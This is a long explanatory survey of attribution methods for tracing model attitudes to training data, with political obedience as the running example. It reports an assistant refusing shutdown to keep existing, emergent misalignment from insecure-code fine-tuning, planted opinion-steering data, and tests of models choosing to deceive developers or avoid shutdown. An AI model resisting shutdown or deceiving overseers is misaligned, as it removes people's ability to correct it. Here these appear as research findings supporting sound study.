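Suppose an investigator gives a base model the opening "When a lawful government gives an unjust order, citizens should" and scores documents by their influence on the continuation "obey it". Many high-ranking documents will probably have nothing to do with favouring obedience, and may rank highly because they make a sentence about governments and citizens more likely, whatever its ending.

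The influence contrast removes most of this effect. The investigator chooses a second answer that differs as little as possible from the first but takes the other side, such as "defy it", and subtracts:

$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,q_{\text{obey}})-I(z,q_{\text{defy}})$$

These invented scores show how the ranking can change:

| Document | Influence on "obey it" | Influence on "defy it" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
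| Civics quiz about unjust orders | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Sermon on honouring rulers | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Essay praising draft resisters | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

The quiz ranks first when documents are scored on "obey it" alone, but it makes both answers more likely by almost the same amount. The sermon ranks first by contrast score, and the essay clearly shifts the model away from obedience.

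Because the loss is a negative log-probability, subtracting one answer's influence score from the other's gives exactly the document's influence on the log-odds of "obey it" against "defy it". This is no longer exact if the software scales each answer's gradient to length 1 before comparing it with the document. To preserve this interpretation, the investigator can subtract the two answers' gradients first and then scale the result.

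*Under the Influence* found that, for factual statements and two grammatical patterns, ranking documents by the correct sentence alone gave much the same list as ranking them by the contrast. For two other patterns, including the choice between "himself" and "herself" in sentences like "The boy hurt himself", the contrast was essential. Questions about obedience probably need it too, since many documents discuss both obeying and refusing.

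As with comparing probabilities, a single pair of answers is not enough. Documents that often use the word "defy" might score strongly negative even if they were about defying gravity rather than authority. Averaging the contrasts over several pairs, such as "comply" and "refuse" or "follow it" and "ignore it", would reduce the effect of any one word.

Word order also affects influence scores. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various training sentences would influence a model's prediction of it. Reworded sentences had a strong influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the description then made no difference, so only the name was having an effect. By this pattern, a document stating that "obedience is what citizens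 owe the state" might barely register for a question that ends in "obedience". Investigators should therefore phrase some questions with the authority first and others with the duty first. Grosse and colleagues caution that this finding is about influence functions, and that full training may generalize across word orders in ways the scores don't capture.

### A model that declined to be shut down

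The best-known use of influence functions to study obedience is by Grosse and colleagues, who worked with models built by the AI company Anthropic. In one conversation, a user told an early assistant that the experiment was over and it was time to shut the assistant down, which required its consent. The assistant refused, writing that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning".

The researchers then looked for training passages that made this reply more likely. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010*, in which the computer Hal counts down to an engine ignition and asks why the crew has to leave. The second was a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. The top result of a separate search, limited to passages that shared vocabulary with the conversation, was a comic dialogue between the parts of a chronically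 ill person's body. These texts share few words with the assistant's reply, but all of them are about continuing to live or operate when faced with an end. Most of the other influential passages were science fiction about machines that behave like people.

For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the conversation but were barely or not at all related to it in meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had "grown accustomed to existing" without bishops. Another argued that an Israeli coalition government without a majority had no right to "continue existing". Someone who sorted these passages by subject might conclude that religion and politics mattered, although the overlap in wording explains the passages' scores.

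The influential passages for other questions changed with model size in the same way. When the assistant planned the mass production of paperclips in the manner of a superintelligence, the influential passages for the largest model were almost all about the dangers of powerful AI, while a highly ranked passage for the smallest model was the word "paper" repeated many times. In the smallest model, the English passages most influential for the shutdown conversation had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but their influence on the translations grew with model size. Results from a small open model may therefore not apply to a large one when tracing political attitudes, and a large model's English answers could depend partly on documents in other languages.

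Even the most influential passages had small effects. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 0.1 means that one more copy of a passage would make the whole reply about 10% more probable, and scores above 0.1 were rare for the 52-billion-parameter model. They conclude that such replies draw on many documents. They also read the results as evidence that the assistant was imitating stories, since they found no influential passages about complex planning. However, they could not rule out planning learned from many passages, each with too little influence to detect.

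Grosse and colleagues computed the scores on pretrained models smaller than the assistant that gave the reply, so the scores can help explain why a model could produce the reply before fine-tuning, but not why the finished assistant gave it. They also ranked passages for the refusal alone, without comparing it with a reply that consents, so they can't rule out that the Hal scene made any emotional conversation about shutting down a machine more likely, whichever way it ended.

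The question concerns the model's obedience to the people who run it. The passages that influenced the reply describe machines and survival, and do not mention states, laws or citizens. Tracing the refusal to science fiction therefore provides no evidence about which documents shape a model's attitude to governments.

### Scoring documents against a trait

An influence score for a single answer can follow incidental details of its wording, whereas an attitude is a tendency that runs through many answers. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replace the answer with a direction inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can often find a direction among these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by training a simple classifier, or probe, to tell texts that show the trait from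 texts that do not. Writing *v* for the direction and *a*(*x*) for the activations on a text *x*, the strength of the trait is *f*ᵥ(*x*) = *v* · *a*(*x*), and the score becomes

$$I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The minus sign is necessary because a supporting document raises the strength of a trait but lowers the loss of an answer. Kowal and colleagues print the formula without it. The method still needs a text *x*, for which they used the answers from the model that showed the trait most strongly.

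The researchers tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They used four datasets, each half harmless examples and half extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and scored every example for its influence on sycophancy and on a trait they called "evil". They then retrained without the highest-scoring examples, or on those examples alone, and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 100.

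For the evil trait in Qwen2.5, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on all the insecure-code data produced an evil score of about 1, while training on only the most influential 10% to 20% produced a score of about 10. The two methods often disagreed about individual examples, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets.

Ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence gave different results in one test. A fine-tuned model had answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, mentioning identity checks, privacy and free-speech law along the way. When the researchers grouped the influential training examples by theme, those found by ordinary influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while those found by Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. An answer about obeying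 the police would also contain plenty of incidental legal vocabulary, which seems likely to skew the results of ordinary influence functions in a similar way.

Concept Influence is no faster than the ordinary method. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while the ordinary method took 1,161, excluding the time needed to estimate the Hessian in both cases. Kowal and colleagues show that two faster techniques roughly approximate Concept Influence. Projection difference, which took 142 seconds, measures how much more strongly a training example expresses the trait than the model's own response to the same prompt. The vector filter, which took 57 seconds, measures only how strongly the example expresses the trait. At these speeds, scoring 3.87 billion documents of similar length on the same hardware would take about 7 years with the vector filter and more than 140 years with Concept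 Influence.

The quick techniques worked well only when the training data resembled the behaviour under study. On the maths errors, which have no obvious connection with evil, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. It did best on real data, the OpenAssistant collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 base model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are all close to the bottom of a 100-point scale, so the practical difference is small.

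To apply the method to political authority, a researcher would need a direction for it. The researcher could train a probe on pairs of texts about the same events, one endorsing obedience to the state and the other rejecting it. The texts should vary in genre and period, or the probe may learn to detect religious language or old-fashioned prose. They should also include cases where the state and the user want different things, to check that the direction doesn't just reflect the assistant's habit of following instructions.

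Applying these methods to pretraining data is a larger step, because all of the experiments used fine-tuning data. Half the examples in the four misalignment datasets were bad by design, whereas documents about obedience are probably a tiny fraction of a web corpus. Projection difference compares a training response with the model's own, so to score a web page, the model would have to write an alternative continuation. The vector filter does not need this continuation, and it is the only one of these methods that takes little enough compute to run casually on a large sample. However, it does not estimate how training on a document changes the model. Kowal and colleagues note that it can score an example highly just because the model would already have written something similar, in which case training on the example would have little effect. On a pretraining corpus, the vector filter would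 find documents that express deference to authority, so it is closer to a corpus audit than to attribution.

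## Checking influence scores and grouping them by document type

An influence function gives every document a score, including documents that had no real effect on the answer. A sermon about honouring rulers would be a convincing top result for the answer "obey it" even if the method had only ranked documents by shared vocabulary. To check the scores, an investigator needs a case where they already know which documents taught the model its answer.

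### Recovering documents that researchers removed

*Under the Influence* describes several such cases. The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, then trained one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. If only the full model handled a test sentence correctly, that model had presumably learned the property from the removed sentences. They then computed influence contrasts for the full model and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

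The experiments used small models with the GPT-2 architecture. The table shows the best precision that any of three influence methods reached with the largest training sets, and how keyword search compared.

| Property | Example | Precision in the top ten | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
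| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same | 26% | Worse |

Low precision does not always mean that the method failed. Many of the other top sentences for the grammatical patterns were related to the property. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy".

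Facts were harder to trace. On Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences named both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% named only one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments named a correct entity. The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

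The test was also weaker for facts. Removing all the sentences that named both entities, and for rarer entities all the sentences that named either, lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model lost 261 facts but, given the accuracy figures, must also have gained nearly 160 that the full model did not know. The researchers attribute such gains to the multiple-choice format, since a city that has disappeared from the training data no longer competes as a wrong answer to other questions. But they trained each model only once, with the data in a different order, so the filtered model may have lost some of the 261 facts by chance. Even a perfect method would not have identified the removed sentences as the source of those facts, because removing them did not cause the loss. The figures of 35% and 26% may therefore be too pessimistic.

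For questions about a particular leader, a page that names the leader but doesn't discuss obedience is probably the equivalent of a sentence that names only Paris. An influence contrast should cancel much of the effect of the leader's name, but not the effect of the word "obey", which is also common in documents unrelated to politics, such as dog-training guides. An investigator should therefore read the top documents before counting them as evidence about politics.

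Attitudes to authority are also harder to trace than anything in this study. The researchers chose properties that a filter can isolate and that plausibly depend on specific sentences, and they warn that other behaviour may arise from interactions across many examples. An investigator could measure the difficulty by writing several thousand documents about an invented country whose citizens owe obedience to an invented official. Training a small model with and without these documents would show whether influence scores can recover text that argues for obedience, rather than text that only mentions the official.

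### Keyword search and matching passages

The keyword search in the table is BM25, a standard formula from search engines. It ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information about the model, so an influence method that does no better than BM25 adds little. BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly because that pattern depends on a few specific words.

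Chang and colleagues found that BM25 is better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that make the model more likely to give that fact as its answer. They measured the latter with a "tail patch", in which they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar's advantage partly reflects the choice of measure, because TrackStar compares gradients, which is already a way to predict the effect of one more training step. A tail patch also measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, not the effect of leaving it out of training altogether.

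Still, tail patches would take little compute in a study of authority. The investigator could take one training step on each of the top sermons, record the change in the log-odds of "obey" against "defy", and do the same for randomly chosen sermons. If both groups changed the log-odds equally, the ranking would be useless for this question.

Chang and colleagues also found that TRAK, an older gradient method, did much worse when it had to search more text. TRAK had performed well in earlier work that hid the right passages among 300 others. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.401 in the small setting and 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. Documents about obedience are scattered among billions, so success on a small, hand-picked collection is weak evidence that a method will work on a whole corpus.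 Influential passages also stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text, so the same methods may work better on Olmo 3 than on the small models in *Under the Influence*.

Other tools look only for exact matches. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, finds long stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. For an answer about an unjust order, it might find "no one is above the law" on thousands of pages. This proves that the phrase was in the corpus, but not that the model would have answered differently without those pages, since it could have learned the same view from other texts and the phrase from anywhere. Exact matching also misses pages that make the same argument in different words. It is more useful for checking whether a questionnaire item was in the training data, because the exact wording matters there.

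### Whether different methods agree

An investigator would have more reason to trust the methods if several of them picked out the same documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning from a separate model) and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven open models on five datasets and compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and dataset.

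Methods from different families agreed little. In one test, the researchers took random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings. The pattern hardly changed from model to model.

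This is a problem if, as a shortcut, investigators score only the documents that a keyword search selects. Word overlap is a poor predictor of which documents a gradient method would rank highly, so the search may discard many of the documents they want. Schoenegger and Roth recommend filtering with a method from the same family as the one used for the final scoring.

Even within the gradient family, simple gradient similarity and full influence functions had a negligible rank correlation, although the scores of one predicted the pairwise choices of the other well. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each question, and that weight can be negative, so two methods can pass the test while ranking the documents in opposite orders. That may be acceptable for finding relevant documents, but a study of authority also has to determine whether a document pushes the model towards obedience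 or away from it.

Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could choose whichever method supports a claim they already wanted to make. The temptation is obvious in a political study, and the simplest protection is to choose the method before seeing results and to report at least one method from another family. Their results come from fine-tuned models in which training changed only a small set of added parameters, so agreement between methods may be higher or lower for pretraining.

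### Scores that change from run to run

The same method can also give an example different influence scores when training is repeated. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then repeated the training, changing only the order of the first two examples of one digit. The example that originally came first had a high influence score in that position and a much lower one when it came later.

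They propose defining influence by whether an observer could tell that the documents were missing. Suppose that a researcher trains a model many times with the sermons and many times without them, and records the probability of "obey" each time. Someone then receives one result and has to decide which group it came from. Write α for the chance of wrongly deciding that the sermons were missing, and β for the chance of failing to notice that they were. If both groups of results follow normal distributions with the same spread, the influence is

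$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In this case, μ is simply the difference between the two averages divided by the spread. If the model says "obey" 40% of the time with the sermons and 38% without them, and results typically vary by 2 points between runs, μ is 1. An observer with an even-handed threshold would then be wrong 31% of the time. At a μ of 3, the error would be about 7%.

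Removing either of two data points can have the same average effect on accuracy, even if the effects vary differently between training runs. Panda and colleagues compare a data point whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points with one whose removal raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Which one is worth removing depends on how many models the developer plans to train. They argue that this ambiguity disappears in practice because training consists of many small steps whose combined effect tends towards a normal distribution, which μ describes completely.

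f-INE estimates μ within one training run to avoid training a model hundreds of times. At many steps, it compares the question's gradient with the gradients of two batches, one that includes the documents and one that does not. The method requires access to the model at every update, so the final weights alone are not enough to apply it to Olmo 3's pretraining.

One of the tests is unusually close to a political attitude, because it uses examples of negative sentiment about a politician, planted in the instruction data for Llama 3.1 8B. Panda and colleagues report that f-INE can reliably detect planted examples that steer the model's opinions. This is good evidence that attribution can work for opinions when the cause is a batch of examples written for that purpose. But ordinary web pages that favour obedience have no common author or wording, and their effects on a pretrained model are probably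 much smaller than the variation between runs.

### Averaging scores over types of document

Averaging over thousands of documents cancels out random errors in their individual scores. The average for a type of document is also closer to what an investigator wants to know than the score of any single document. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, applied this idea to the Dolma 3 corpus and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to find out which parts of the corpus support reasoning about social situations, and whether these differ from the parts that support science.

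The researchers first removed repeated documents. By their count, the 3.87 billion documents in the training mix include 1.26 billion unique ones. They then used classifiers to sort the web pages and PDFs, about 87% of the unique documents, into 24 topics, such as Politics, Religion and Literature, and 24 formats, such as news article, legal notice and question-and-answer forum. They drew up to 10,000 documents from each of the 576 combinations of topic and format, for a total of 5.68 million.

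They used TrackStar to estimate each document's influence on the correct answers to four tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge covers scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU cover knowledge of the social sciences and of science and technology. They computed the documents' gradients with the base model and the questions' gradients with the finished assistant, which follows the test format better. Combining the two sets is valid only if post-training did not change how they relate, which would be risky to assume for a political attitude.

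Finally, they averaged the scores in each bin and rescaled the averages so that the 576 bins have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each test. They read positive values as support for the correct answers and negative values as opposition, but after rescaling, a negative value means only that the bin is below average.

The other three tests drew the most support from technical documentation, whereas SocialIQA drew on customer support pages, question-and-answer forums and literature. *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, the study's project page (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), highlights the bin that combines Literature with customer support, which seems to consist largely of short questions and answers for book clubs. The bin scored +16.0 for SocialIQA and between −1.9 and −7.3 for the other tests.

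The value of 16 standard deviations affects most of the summary figures. The squares of the 576 values must add up to 576, and the square of 16 is 256, so the book-club bin alone supplies 44% of the variance in SocialIQA's profile. The paper names Literature as the topic that most distinguishes SocialIQA from ARC-Challenge, with a difference of 0.91 after averaging over formats, but about 0.75 of that comes from the same bin. The paper also reports that SocialIQA's profile correlates with those of the other tests at only 0.06 to 0.22. Leaving out the bin would raise these correlations to roughly 0.35, still well below the 0.76 to 0.86 that the paper's text gives for the other three tests among themselves. Social reasoning therefore seems to draw on different text, but the evidence that literature in general supports it is weak.

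Attribution usually aims to explain what shaped an existing model, which calls for each bin's total influence rather than its average per document. Averages are better suited to deciding what to add to a corpus. The book-club bin holds about 34,000 of the corpus's 1.1 billion documents, so leaving out the whole bin might have a tiny effect despite its high average. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by size, the signs stayed the same, but the largest contributions to SocialIQA came from technical pages and tutorials.

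### Testing the scores by unlearning

Matlin and colleagues checked their scores by training the base model to unlearn chosen documents. Each training step made those documents harder to predict while keeping a sample of other documents easy to predict. The researchers stopped when the chosen documents were as hard for the model to predict as shuffled versions of them were for the original model.

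For each of the 24 topics, they made the model forget the 200 documents with the highest influence on a test, and compared this with making it forget 200 random documents from the same topic. They did three runs per topic. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost when it forgot the influential documents than when it forgot the random ones.

| Test | Median extra loss | 95% interval |
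|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The influence scores clearly identified useful documents for SocialIQA. The evidence is weak or absent for the two knowledge tests, and on ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less harm than forgetting random ones.

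The random controls come from the same topic, so the experiment tests the choice of documents within a topic, not whether a high-scoring topic matters more than a low-scoring one. When the researchers did compare topics, the influence scores were poor predictors of how much damage unlearning a topic would do. On three parts of a test about understanding other people's intentions and feelings, making the model forget documents from the Social Life topic did by far the most damage, but that topic had only middling influence. Across all 24 topics, influence and damage were essentially uncorrelated. For both MMLU tests, the highest-scoring bin belonged to the Industrial topic, which was a weak target for unlearning.

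In a separate series of runs, the model unlearned 2,000 documents from one topic at a time. As a control, it also unlearned 2,000 documents from the whole corpus. Unlearning the control documents did about as much damage as unlearning those from many of the single topics, so much of the damage probably came from the unlearning procedure itself.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) presents the experiment as a test of what happens if someone deletes the data, but unlearning goes further than deletion. A model that had never seen a particular essay would still predict it more easily than a shuffled version, because it has learned English and something about the subject. Unlearning the essay until the model predicts it no better than scrambled text may therefore damage abilities the model would have had without it. Comparing influential with random documents removes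 part of this problem, but only if unlearning each group does equal collateral damage.

### Adapting the design to political authority

The same design could in principle trace attitudes to authority, but this is untested, and several parts would have to change.

The bins would need new labels because the Politics topic covers legislation, campaigns, geopolitics and activism, so it includes both government statements and calls to defy them. If half the documents in a bin push the model towards obedience and half push it equally hard the other way, the average influence score is zero and the bin looks irrelevant. Bins based on the codes from a corpus audit about obedience would separate documents with opposing stances. Thirty kinds of document with three stances each would make 90 bins. At 10,000 documents per bin, computing the gradients would take about 3,200 processor-hours, judging by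 the 20,000 hours that Matlin and colleagues needed for their sample. Scoring additional questions would then take very little computation.

The questions would also need controls. In one of the study's comparisons, documentation about politics had a positive influence on all 12 social and moral tests, with an average score of 3.5, but its average on the two science tests that served as controls was 3.6. This is presumably because formal, careful prose helps with any exam question. Researchers who scored only the answer "obey" might therefore find the same bin at the top and conclude that political texts teach obedience. Contrasting "obey" with "defy" should cancel most of this effect. Questions in the same format about an unrelated subject, such as whether to follow a recipe, would show how much remained.

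Matlin and colleagues used an answer key and interpreted a test only if the model performed clearly better than chance. Questions about attitudes have no correct answers, so the equivalent requirement is that the model leans the same way when a question is reworded. The number of questions also matters. A sarcasm test with only 178 questions gave noticeably noisier results than SocialIQA, which supplied 10,000, so AuAu's 354 statements would need many paraphrases and opposites.

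The unlearning check would have to compare different kinds of document as well as documents of the same kind. In separate runs, the investigator could make the model unlearn the 200 most influential sermons, 200 random sermons and 200 random court judgments. After each run, the investigator would record the change in the log-odds of "obey" against "defy" and any change in the answers to unrelated questions. Without the court judgments, the experiment could show that the influence scores had identified the right sermons, but not that sermons matter more than other texts.

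### Why adding up scores misses group effects

Averaging reduces random errors, but not the systematic error that can come from adding up the scores of a group. The sum is accurate only if removing each document has the same effect regardless of which others are missing, which is often false when the model can learn the same thing from several of them.

Suppose that a model's tendency to favour obedience depends on the number *n* of documents that recommend it:

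$$s(n)=1-e^{-n/1000}$$

The first thousand documents have a large effect, and later ones add less and less. If the corpus contains 2,500 sermons and 2,500 civics textbooks that recommend obedience, *s* is 0.993. Removing one document lowers it by less than 0.00001. The individual effects of all 5,000 documents add up to a predicted drop of 0.03, but removing them all would lower *s* by 0.99, about 30 times as much. For the sermons alone, the predicted drop is 0.017 and the actual drop is 0.075. The tendency could therefore depend entirely on a group of documents even if every document in it had a low score.

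The error can also go the other way. For example, some pages might say that "the Wardens" are a country's police, and others that citizens must obey the Wardens. If the model learns that citizens must obey the police only when trained on both sets, removing either one eliminates the effect. Each set then seems responsible for the whole effect, so adding their scores counts it twice.

More accurate influence scores for single documents would not fix this, because the error comes from adding the scores together. The investigator has to remove the documents as a group, by unlearning or retraining, and has to remove the sermons and the textbooks both separately and together.

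### A most influential document for every answer

Sun et al. object more generally that every behaviour has a most influential document, so finding it does not explain the behaviour. A ranking of the documents that support an answer does not explain why they outweighed the documents that oppose it.

The mathematics of influence functions bears this out. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the documents cancel, so the scores of the whole corpus for any answer *q* also cancel:

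$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(z_i,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)=0$$

The scores in the earlier example with the four numbers −1, 0, 0 and 3 follow this rule: −0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and 1.25 add up to zero. The scores of supporting and opposing documents would cancel exactly both for a model that nearly always says "obey" and for one that nearly always says "defy". In practice they cancel only approximately, because real models stop short of the minimum and most software rescales the gradients. Even so, neither the top-ranked documents nor the total score shows whether the model favors obeying or defying.

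The objection rules out explanations such as "the model favours obedience because this sermon has the highest score." It could still be true that the model would favour obedience less if it were trained without the sermons as a group. That claim is about a different training run, so its truth doesn't depend on how the documents rank. Influence scores can help to choose which groups to test.

Explaining why one side prevailed requires other evidence. The texts in favour of obedience may have been more numerous, repeated more often, or seen later in training, or post-training may have determined the answer. A corpus audit can measure the number of texts and how often they were repeated, and retraining without each side's texts can compare their effects directly. Suppose a model answers "obey" 70% of the time. If training without 10,000 sermons lowers this to 40%, and training without 10,000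 essays on resistance raises it only to 75%, the sermons had far more effect, even if an essay had the highest influence score of any single document.

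## Retraining with and without chosen documents

If influence scores suggest that sermons make a model favour obedience, a researcher can check this by comparing models trained with and without the sermons, as long as the training runs are otherwise alike. The earliest studies of this kind fell well short of that condition because they compared whole collections of text that differed in many ways.

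### Two Chinese encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared word embeddings that other researchers had trained with the same algorithm on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia. A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Baidu Baike reviews edits before publishing them and, on sensitive subjects such as national leaders, accepts only government media as sources. Chinese Wikipedia has no such review, and the Chinese government blocks it.

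Yang and Roberts measured how much closer a political word is to positive words than to negative ones:

$$s(t,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{p\in A}\cos(t,p)-\operatorname{mean}_{q\in B}\cos(t,q)$$

Here *t* is the political word, *A* is a set of positive words and *B* is a set of negative words. If "election" has an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with the positive words and 0.20 with the negative ones, its score is 0.10. The researchers used two pairs of sets, one from the Communist Party's propaganda themes (stability and prosperity versus chaos and decline) and the other from a general dictionary of evaluative words.

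The table gives the difference between the encyclopedias in standard deviations. A negative number means that Baidu Baike's embeddings were less favourable to the concept than Wikipedia's.

| Concept | Propaganda words | General evaluative words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
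| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |

By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Of these six concepts, only democracy, social control and the Communist Party differed clearly on both sets of words.

Yang and Roberts then trained classifiers to label Chinese news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings. The best classifier was about equally accurate with either set of embeddings (82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia), but the errors differed. Classifiers using Baidu Baike's embeddings rated headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively than those using Wikipedia's. Ratings of headlines about social control or surveillance did not differ significantly, so the favourable associations with state control did not carry over to this task.

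The study found that the choice of encyclopedia changes a program's associations, but it did not test whether censorship is the reason. Baidu Baike is about 16 times larger than Chinese Wikipedia and has different contributors. Yang and Roberts say they cannot isolate censorship from such differences, partly because censorship also affects who chooses to contribute and what they know. An embedding also contains only associations between words, which are quite different from an answer about whether to obey.

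### Partisan text and the political compass

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave 14 language models the political compass, an online test with 62 statements. It scores respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Google's BERT and its relatives scored as more authoritarian than OpenAI's GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggested that the early models had learned from books, whereas later ones learned mostly from web text, which tends to be more liberal.

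The explanation about books is a conjecture, because the researchers did not train one model on books and an otherwise identical one on web text, and BERT and GPT differ in much more than their data. The researchers also tested the two groups of models differently, which could account for some of the gap. BERT-type models filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement", while GPT-type models generated a reply that another program classified as agreement or disagreement.

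A proper test would also have to separate the effect of books from the effect of old texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. If that model favoured obedience more than a modern one, the cause could be that its texts are old or that they come from print. Finding out which would require further models of the same design, trained on the same amount of text, such as one trained on recent books and one on recent web pages.

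Feng and colleagues tested whether partisan text can shift a model's political leaning. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and Reddit, making six corpora of similar size, and continued pretraining RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and GPT-2 on each. Left-leaning text generally moved the models towards the left and libertarian ends of the axes, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. The largest shift they highlight came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). Most shifts were small, and training RoBERTa on more text and for longer did not push it to either extreme.

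This is good evidence that further training can shift political answers, but weak evidence about authority. The researchers chose the corpora by left-right leaning, and the social axis combines several subjects, including whether one-party states have the advantage of avoiding the arguments that delay progress in a democracy and whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. A model could move a long way along the axis without changing its answers about obeying the state. Feng and colleagues themselves list criticisms of the test, including vague statements, unclear scoring and a libertarian bias.

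### What each design can show

Researchers now use three designs, which support different conclusions.

| Design | Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | A model trained from scratch on a corpus, and one trained on the same corpus without the chosen documents | The attitude depended on those documents |
| Addition | A model trained from scratch on a corpus, and one trained on the same corpus with extra documents mixed in | Documents of this kind can shift the attitude, at the dose tested |
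| Continued pretraining | An existing model before and after further training on the chosen documents | Documents of this kind can shift an attitude that the model already has, when they come last |

Retraining a model without certain documents is the only direct test of whether those documents shaped its attitudes. Adding documents to the pretraining data, or continuing pretraining on them as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2 and Chinese state news, tests what effect that kind of document can have.

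The meaning of a "no difference" result also depends on the design. If removing sermons changes nothing, the model may have learned the same attitude from other documents. If adding sermons changes nothing, the corpus may already contain so many that a few more make no difference. With continued pretraining, the model may have been trained on too little sermon text to change its attitude.

### Removing and adding text about AI

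*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published experiment of this kind. The experiment concerns the conduct of AI systems, not political authority, so its results are not evidence about how models come to favour or reject obedience to governments. It is useful here as an example of method because it combines all three designs at a realistic scale.

The researchers tested whether models learn to misbehave from text about misbehaving AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on about 50 billion more. The first model had ordinary data. For the second, a blocklist removed text about AI and unfavourable text about other intelligent non-humans, such as the computer HAL 9000. The other two had ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which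 an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered 2,671 of these. The researchers held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to check whether any effect spread to situations the documents did not describe.

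| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

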